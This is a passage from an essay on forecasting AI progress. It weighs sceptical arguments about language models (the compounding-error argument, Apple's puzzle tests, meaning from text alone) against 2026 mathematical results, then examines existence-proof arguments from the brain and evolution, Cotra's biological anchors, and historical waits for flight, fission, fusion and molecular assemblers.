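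The theorems in *Perceptrons* (1969) still hold. Only the book's guesses about larger networks were wrong, and the first of them was not refuted for 17 years.

### Meaning from text alone

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that meaning is a relation between language and something outside it, so a model that learns only from text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages. It gets by with small talk, but when an islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never come across the things the words refer to.

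Bender and Koller also made a testable prediction. They asked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, to complete "Three plus five equals", and it gave wrong answers. As Guerzhoy recounts, they concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. In 2020, the year their paper appeared, OpenAI published GPT-3, a much larger model of the same kind, which answered two-digit addition problems with 100% accuracy in OpenAI's tests. Guerzhoy suggests that GPT-2 may have been too small, or that text may be enough to learn something like a model of the world.

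The prediction was wrong, but that doesn't refute the philosophical claim that training on text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If meaning by definition requires contact with something outside language, no test score counts against the claim. But we also can't tell from the claim which tasks a model will fail at. When Bender and Koller tried to derive such a task from it, they picked one that a model could soon do.

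They left open whether models could learn meaning from text combined with images, or from computer code together with its expected output. Leading models now learn from both, so the argument no longer applies to them directly. The wider dispute continues among people who accept all the test results. In a public debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that AI needs grounding in the senses, and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that it doesn't. LeCun's requirement is fairly loose. He said in a 2024 interview that AI could be grounded in a simulated reality (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

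### Do errors compound until long answers fail?

LeCun also has a mathematical argument against language models. They produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token depends on the ones before it. Suppose that every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

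P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 1%, a 100-token answer is correct about 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004%. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, LeCun showed a slide in September 2025 that stated the assumption that errors are independent and described the problem as "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

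The algebra is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists its three assumptions: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from an error. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun conceded in the 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption.

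The assumption about recovery matters most. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 20% chance at each step of getting back. Its chance of being on track then levels off at 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%, however long the work is. Miranda proposes to test whether a model of this kind fits real systems better than LeCun's formula does, especially systems that include a verifier such as Lean.

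Dropping the other assumptions doesn't necessarily help language models. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how errors that remain in a model's context could make later errors more likely, so that the error rate grows by a constant factor with every step. The paper offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure the factor. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that errors aren't spread evenly over tokens. That is probably true, but unevenness alone wouldn't make long answers reliable. If only ten tokens out of 100 can be wrong, each with a 10% chance of error, the whole answer is correct 35% of the time, slightly less than the 37% when every token has a 1% chance of error.

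Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, measured how accuracy falls with length. They gave three language models eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts in total, and found that a formula like LeCun's fits the results poorly. In their explanation, small inaccuracies build up in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, and a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. Their own formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c is

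a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

The table compares the three patterns. It uses LeCun's formula with an error rate of 1%, Raju and Netrapalli's formula with r set to give the same accuracy at length 100, and the example with a 20% chance of recovery.

| Length | Independent errors, no recovery | Raju and Netrapalli, q = 2 | On track at the end, with recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | nearly 100% | 96% |
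| 100 | 37% | 37% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.5% | 95% |

The last column applies to work that a system can go back and repair, such as a proof, but not to an answer in which every token has to be right the first time. For answers like that, LeCun is right that accuracy falls with length, although it seems to stay high for longer and then fall less steeply than his formula implies. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fit some tasks imperfectly and failed completely on one.

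### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 a group at Apple published what many people took as proof that language models can't really reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by degrees:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of n disks between pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. It takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
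- Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers in a row have to swap places.
- River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom.
- Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some level of difficulty. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves) and almost never solved it with eight (255 moves). It failed River Crossing with as few as three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability and that current approaches might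 be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days and was mostly written by the AI model Claude Opus. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted those cases as failures. That mistake doesn't explain the failure with three pairs, which is solvable.

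Lawsen also argued that the models ran into output length limits. At about 10 tokens a move, the limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. But an eight-disk solution needs only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before the limit. He attributes this to models cutting long lists short, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, the models usually wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials. That shows they knew the algorithm, a standard textbook exercise, but not that they could carry it out.

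*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still broke down at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi, so output length can't be the whole explanation. But it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is, and a collapse at a certain length in one puzzle is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

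Five months after Apple's paper, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made a separate request for each move, with only the information that the move required. They threw out badly formatted answers, which tended to be wrong in other ways too, and kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one, the right answer wins with probability

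p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million steps, so a run of a million steps succeeds about 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁷⁷. The real run had no errors and didn't need the most advanced models.

Voting works only if a model's mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. People had also decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, so the experiment shows that ordinary language models can carry out a very long plan reliably, but not that they can come up with one. The networks inside the system are of the kind LeCun calls doomed. He could fairly say that a system with a million requests and a vote on each is the major redesign he called for, but that redesign took months and didn't require a new theory of intelligence.

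Apple's measurements still describe how the models of early 2025 performed in a single pass, but the conclusion that the whole approach faces a barrier has held up much less well.

### The mathematics of 2026

Three results from 2026 refute another common belief, that language models could only recombine what they had read and so would never produce original mathematics.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*.

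On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the day after its release.

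Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute a quantity called the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. The determinant, whose formula differs only in its plus and minus signs, is easy to compute. Both proofs have versions in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses the proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

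Nobody had found these proofs before, so they could not have been in the models' training data. Mathematicians had worked on all three problems for decades, so the companies had not invented easy problems for their models. Most proofs by people recombine known techniques, and a critic can still say that these do too. But if recombination can prove the Riemann hypothesis, saying that a model only recombines no longer identifies anything it can't do.

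The Riemann proof also counts against the compounding argument. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of an error that nobody could repair, the chance of the whole proof being correct would have been about 1 in 24 million. But Lean rejects a faulty step, and whoever wrote it can try again.

The Riemann proof does not refute narrower claims about what AI cannot do. Because Alpöge guided Claude, the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done without a mathematician. It also doesn't show that AI can explain its discoveries well, since TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) describes the proof as unreadable to humans.

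Claims that current methods cannot learn on the job are also still open, because few jobs give the instant feedback that a proof checker does. A new employee learns over months from colleagues, customers and mistakes, and retains those lessons even though much of what they learn is never written down. A language model's connections normally stay fixed after training, so it loses what it learns during one job unless someone saves it in notes or trains the model again. A model could therefore prove great theorems without getting any better at a job over a year of doing it.

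The same goes for physical work. In April 2026 LeCun said that language models are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", as The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026) reports. "Completely" is too strong, because language models can now control robots in some simple tasks. But a proof about prime numbers is no evidence that a machine can repair a boiler in a cramped cellar. (The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel does infer from mathematics that AI research will advance quickly too, but that is also work on a computer.)

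### Are sceptics right that people forget the failures?

Sceptics complain that people remember the tasks AI was never supposed to do and then did, but don't count the tasks it still fails at. The complaint is fair. A success happens on a particular day and makes the news, while a continuing failure usually goes unreported. One success can also refute a claim that a method can't do something, but only a theorem can confirm it. Minsky and Papert's guess and Bender and Koller's arithmetic example are famous partly because they were wrong. Nobody has a full list of such claims, so nobody knows what share of them turned out to be false.

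The refuted claims also lasted for such different lengths of time that they don't reliably indicate how long the others will last. The pessimism about networks with several layers lasted 17 years, and the prediction about arithmetic lasted less than one. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and had produced a smaller result about the zeta function instead. The proof came three months later, so a claim in August that the hypothesis was beyond Claude would have been correct about that attempt but refuted before the end of the year.

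Several limits have held. In the tests on Tower of Hanoi and other repetitive tasks, accuracy in a single pass always fell as the tasks got longer. Those tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may stay accurate on much longer tasks, but developers still rely on checkers and repeated attempts for long work that has to be exact. Language models also still state falsehoods confidently, and nobody has found a way to stop this entirely. In his 2025 talk, LeCun asked where his domestic robot was, and where he could find a "Level-5" car, one that drives itself anywhere a person could. More than a year later, he could still ask both questions. They have held up better than his formula, perhaps because anyone can see whether a machine does these tasks, while the formula describes a mechanism that engineers could work around.

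## What do the human brain and other existence proofs show about timing?

The human brain is the existence proof that people cite most often in arguments about AI. It is small, uses little power, and can learn any of the mental work that AGI would have to do. But engineers didn't design it, so it gives no direct evidence of how long they would need to design something as capable.

### From the brain to "before long"

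Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, tried to get from the brain to a prediction in explicit steps. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. His first argument is about emulation, which here means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
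3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. He deliberately doesn't count everything that could prevent AI, such as being unable to build it, because the conclusion would then be little more than that AI will arrive unless something prevents it. He admits in a footnote that a lack of resources could be classed either way, which matters a lot for dates. If an emulation cost more than the world economy produces, a defender could say that people have the capacity to build one and that the lack of resources is the defeater. The argument would then survive without predicting anything.

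Biology supports the first premise, since every organ that scientists understand works by physical laws. The third is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and sets aside whether an emulation would be conscious. Only the second premise concerns timing, and he gives two reasons for it. One is that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes, which is a claim about what is possible in principle and implies no date. The other is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines. This is a claim about the rate of progress, and the evidence for it comes from recent science rather than from the brain. Someone in the year 1000 could have argued from the brain alone, with equal justification, that AI was coming before long.

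The second argument starts from the premise that evolution produced human-level intelligence. If evolution could do it, the argument goes, people can produce AI before long, so there will be AI before long unless something prevents it. Chalmers defends the middle step by arguing that evolution works without foresight, while engineers can plan, so engineers should be much faster. They probably are, but the date depends on how much faster. Evolution took about four billion years, so engineers would need 4,000 years if they worked a million times faster and 40 years if they worked a hundred million times faster.

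Chalmers's own forecast didn't come from either argument. He thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He would have been surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but gave it a better than even chance before 2100. (He also argued that human-level AI would soon lead to far more capable AI, which is a separate question.)

### Observers always find that evolution succeeded

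Someone can accept that evolution produced the brain and still deny that the task was easy, because evolution may have been lucky. The same possibility arose with Guerzhoy's dilemma about P and NP. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares a universe in which most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with one in which only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In both, everyone who asks how hard the task was lives on a planet where evolution succeeded. The paper calls this an observation selection effect. Observers would see that evolution succeeded on their planet under either hypothesis, so this observation seems to give no reason to prefer one to the other.

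Whether that is right depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, an observer reasons as if drawn at random from all the observers in some class. Suppose ten people wake up in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand do if it lands tails. Someone who wakes in room 7 should then favour heads by 100 to 1, because the chance of being in that room is 1 in 10 under heads and 1 in 1,000 under tails. Applied to evolution, the assumption gives the result in the previous paragraph, since all evolved observers see that evolution succeeded, however likely or unlikely that success was.

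The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. The person in room 7 then ends up at even odds, because the larger number of people under tails exactly offsets the first effect. If easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, the assumption makes it 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence. That objection is hard to disagree with, but the rest of their case doesn't depend on the conclusion.

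The selection effect doesn't undermine the evidence from convergent evolution. Observers must find intelligence in their own ancestry, but they need not find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools too, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. So evolution probably didn't need extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to a crow's.

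This evidence covers only part of the path to human-level intelligence. Nervous systems themselves seem to have evolved only once, so all these animals may owe their intelligence to the same unlikely event. Crow intelligence may also be a dead end that evolution can't extend to human level, much as engineers can't extend a chess program to do legal work. No second species has reached human level, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Shulman lists the remaining possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, the last stretch from crows or chimpanzees was hard, or the common ancestor's brain was unusually easy to extend.

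Timing provides another clue. Call a step in evolution hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps in time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. On planets where evolution succeeds at all within a habitable period T, the chance that it has succeeded by an earlier time t is therefore

P(success by t, if success by T) = (t/T)ⁿ.

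Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so intelligent life appeared about 80% of the way through the time available. If its evolution required seven hard steps, each unlikely to happen in that time, 21% of the planets that evolve intelligent life would do so as early as Earth did. With 100 hard steps, only about one in five billion would. The evolution of intelligence therefore probably didn't depend on hundreds of such steps.

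The evolution of human intelligence could have depended on a few extremely unlikely steps. The economist Robin Hanson compares this to a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks, when we hear only about the burglars who succeed. In those successful cases, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years both take about a quarter of an hour. The fossil record can therefore limit how many hard steps there were, but it provides very little evidence of how hard they were.

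Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the argument from evolution but doesn't defeat it. I think their more important point about timing is that even if intelligence was easy to evolve, the argument doesn't show that engineers can find in decades what evolution found in billions of years. Predicting AI "before long" depends on that claim, and they say plainly that support for it has to come from outside the argument. Someone who is confident enough about engineers could make the same prediction without appealing to evolution.

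One way to build AI without relying on engineers' ingenuity is to rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that simulating a billion years of evolution in one year, with the world's roughly 10²⁵ neurons, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶, and computers had been taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that pace, they would reach the low figure in 100 years and the high figure in 188. (The inputs for the simplest neuron models seem to give 10³⁴, which would add 20 years to the low figure.) Engineers could skip much of the work, since most natural selection was for things like immune systems rather than intelligence. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. A saving of 10²⁵ would put the project within reach of today's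 largest data centres even on the high estimate, while a saving of 10⁵ would leave it far out of reach.

### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used the human brain to estimate when "transformative" AI could be built. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it. A model is transformative if running many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

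Cotra's forecast uses the brain to set six anchors, each a different estimate of how much computation it took to produce a human mind. The lifetime anchor counts what one brain computes between birth and the age of 32. The evolution anchor counts what all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons. The other four use the brain's processing speed to estimate how much training a neural network of comparable size would need. Epoch AI summarises each anchor's median and the weight Cotra gave it.

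| Anchor | Median training computation (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% |

For the neural network anchors, Cotra used a formula that amounts to

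training computation = F × H × N.

F is the number of operations the model performs to process what a person processes in one second. Cotra centred it on 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain. N is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with the model's size. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. H can be about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but it could be years for a skill whose value takes that long to show. A one-year horizon takes about 30 million times as much computation as a one-second horizon.

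Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought every value from one second to several years was plausible. The brain doesn't settle which value is right, because a child learns some things in seconds and others over years, and feedback in evolution came a generation at a time. So although the method started from biology, the choice between 10³² and 10³⁷ was a judgement about machine learning.

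The evolution anchor may also be too low to serve as an upper limit, though people sometimes treat it as one because they assume that rerunning evolution would surely be enough. If only one planet in a trillion produces intelligence, a faithful rerun would have to cover about a trillion planets, which raises the figure to 10⁵³.

To convert estimates of the computation needed into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Cotra also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. With these assumptions, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median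 was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid seeming too precise. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, Cotra's conservative assumptions moved the median to 2090 and the aggressive ones to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called this kind of forecast a trick that never works. His best evidence is an earlier forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated from the workings of the retina that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match that speed around 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive.

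Yudkowsky argues that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He draws an analogy with energy. The brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that such a prediction would be silly because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They don't know how an AGI would use computation, and Yudkowsky thinks that if they did, predictions based on the brain's computation would look just as silly.

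Yudkowsky adds that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. The requirement must fall as knowledge grows, so the available computing power will eventually meet it, but nobody can say when. He thinks AGI is solvable in principle "because human brains solve it", and that people will eventually build it, but he denies that the brain's existence helps predict when.

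The energy comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because researchers already had evidence in 2020 that neural networks improve predictably with more computation, and nobody had similar evidence about power consumption. But that evidence came from neural networks, so it supports Cotra's use of computation as a measure more than it supports the specific amounts she took from biology.

### How the forecast looks now

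The blog Astral Codex Ten returned to the question in February 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, which defends the method but rejects the date it produced. Progress since 2020 did come largely from bigger training runs, as Cotra had expected, and no new paradigm has made computation irrelevant. Spending and chip prices also stayed fairly close to her assumptions. Her large error was to assume that algorithmic efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, while later estimates put the growth at about 200%, a tripling every year.

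Cotra had based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a broad task than on a narrow benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on old tasks that are nearly solved. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

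Effective computation, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, grew about 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 10²³ operations, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3 × 10³⁴. Closing that gap would take about 21 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, until about 2041, but only about 11 years at 10.7-fold, until about 2031. Cotra's median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow down and gave weight to higher anchors. When John Crox put the newer numbers into a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

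Faster growth also makes the forecast depend less on the biological anchor. If the anchor is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date shifts by more than five years at the slower rate but by less than three at the faster one. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the forecast. This partly answers Yudkowsky, since a very crude comparison turned out to be good enough, but it also partly supports him, because most of the information about dates came from trends in computing and very little from the brain. He had also expected AGI before 2050, because he thought researchers would look for methods that needed less compute than the ones Cotra extrapolated. They found such methods, mostly by improving the existing approach.

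The revised forecast of 2030 can't be checked yet, and it assumes that growth of 10.7-fold a year can continue, which becomes harder as training runs take up more of the world's chips and electricity. The forecast is also for transformative AI, which means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AGI could exist in 2030 and still take another decade or more to have that effect, in which case Cotra's original date might turn out to be about right.

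Cotra has revised her forecasts as evidence came in. By 2022 her median was 2040, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she wrote that her predictions about software engineering from that January already felt much too conservative. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have also shortened their timelines. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant losing all its human programmers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasts like these rely on measurements of AI capabilities that Moravec didn't have.

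### Does the brain's complexity mean a long wait?

Some people use the brain to argue for late dates instead of early ones. They say engineers have a long way to go because the brain is complicated, efficient and poorly understood, and evolution took an immense time to make it. Kokotajlo answered this argument with a comparison to birds, a few years before those forecasts.

Evolution makes things complicated and efficient whether or not a simpler design would work. A bird has feathers that heal and regrow, senses tiny eddies in the air and can soar for hours without flapping. In 1900 nobody could build any of that, and aeroplanes turned out not to need it. Similarly, the human brain would look the same even if a simple neural network ten times its size were enough for AGI, so its complexity is almost no evidence against AGI arriving early. To make a good case against an early date from the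 brain's complexity, a sceptic has to name a specific property of the brain and show both that AGI needs it and that engineers won't find it soon.

This seems right to me, and it puts the burden of proof in the right place. Kokotajlo's example of a property that might meet the standard is learning from little data. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks do, and an AGI that had to learn new jobs might need the same ability.

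Kokotajlo also made a positive case, which he described as weak evidence. He guessed that engines with too little power for their weight had held back flight, and that aeroplanes would have appeared soon after engines matched the muscles of birds. He then had an assistant collect data, which fitted the guess, since the Wright brothers' engine had a power-to-weight ratio close to that of bird muscle. By analogy, AGI might appear soon after computers can train a network as big as the brain for as long as a human lifetime.

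The analogy with flight may make AI look easier to build than it is. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once, so flight may be easier to arrive at. Kokotajlo also chose a case in which he knew the invention had worked. He said he would like to see whether flight was typical of attempts to build things that already existed in nature.

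### Four things that people knew to be possible

Birds had always shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion, the basic layout of a modern aeroplane. In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider that produced much less lift than they expected from published tables, and Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, measured the lift of some 200 small wings, and flew in December 1903. About ten weeks earlier, an editorial writer at The New York Times had used a kind of biological anchor, reasoning from the slow evolution of birds' wings that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years.

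Wilbur Wright knew all along that flight was possible. He was a leading expert with the best data in the world, but his estimate of how long it would take to achieve was too long by a factor of about 25.

Radioactivity had shown since the 1890s that atoms contain a great deal of energy, but nobody knew how to get it out. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he had in mind, which was to fire particles at atoms. Nearly all the particles missed, so the experiments used far more energy than they released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech in London and soon thought of a different method, a chain reaction in which each split nucleus releases neutrons that split more. Szilard didn't know which element would work. Chemists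 in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

Fusion looked at least as promising. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that the Sun shines by turning hydrogen into helium, and suggested that people might one day control that energy source. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and in 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In December 2022, lasers at the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target and the fusion reaction released 3.15 megajoules. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. However, the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, and no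 fusion power plant exists yet.

The Sun was a poor guide to engineering a fusion reactor. It holds its fuel together by gravity, which no machine on Earth can copy, and it burns so slowly that each cubic metre of its core produces only a few hundred watts, so a useful reactor has to work differently and far more intensely. Fusion also counts against the idea that one can predict when an invention will arrive from its key variables. Physicists have known since the 1950s roughly what temperature, density and confinement time a reactor needs, but reaching them took decades of specialised work. By contrast, car makers were already improving light engines for their own reasons when the Wrights needed one. AI has been more like flight, because the video game industry and other businesses paid for much of the early progress in its chips.

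In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea of a molecular assembler, a tiny machine that would build objects by putting reactive molecules exactly where they should go. His existence proof was the living cell, whose ribosomes are molecular machines that assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

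When Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley exchanged letters in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, both appealed to biology. Drexler argued that ribosomes and enzymes build molecules without the "fingers" Smalley said an assembler would need, so Smalley's objection couldn't be sound. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, and that a machine built on the same principle could make only the kinds of things living cells make, not a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. Drexler said that he had never proposed using enzymes, and that his assemblers would work more like machines in a factory. That left the ribosome as weak evidence for either side. It proves that molecular machines can build proteins to order in water, but not whether dry mechanical ones can build almost anything, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler since the exchange.

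The next table measures each wait from two starting points, both of which a reasonable historian could choose.

| Goal | What showed it was possible | From an early proposal | From a later landmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (1903) | Birds | 104 years (Cayley's 1799 design) | 2 years (Wilbur's 1901 doubt) |
| Nuclear chain reaction (1942) | Energy released by radioactivity | 9 years (Szilard's 1933 idea) | 4 years (uranium split in 1938) |
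| Fusion ignition (2022) | The Sun | 102 years (Eddington's 1920 proposal) | 70 years (hydrogen bomb in 1952) |
| Fusion power plant | The Sun | Over 106 years so far | Over 74 years so far |
| Molecular assembler | Ribosomes | Over 67 years so far (a 1959 talk by Richard Feynman) | About 40 years so far (Drexler's 1986 book) |

This table doesn't support an estimate of the typical waiting time. The three finished waits average 72 years when measured from the early proposals and 25 when measured from the later landmarks, though the events are the same. Both averages also make the typical wait look shorter than it is, because they leave out the unfinished waits, which are bound to be long but whose final lengths nobody knows.

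The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the choice of dates. People who expect AGI soon often cite the Wrights and Szilard, while those who doubt it often cite fusion. These cases are famous because they went surprisingly well or surprisingly badly, so a case with an ordinary wait would probably not have been chosen. Effort also differed enormously. Two bicycle makers paid for the first aeroplane themselves, while a wartime government backed the work on the chain reaction. A real base rate would require a long list of natural abilities that people have tried to copy, from photosynthesis to spider silk, with the starting dates fixed before anyone looked up how the attempts turned out.

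## How do measurements of AI progress become forecast dates?

Many current forecasts start from measurements of what AI systems can do, and the best known of these is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in March 2025. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It isn't how long the model can work alone, since AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

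### From stopwatch to trend line

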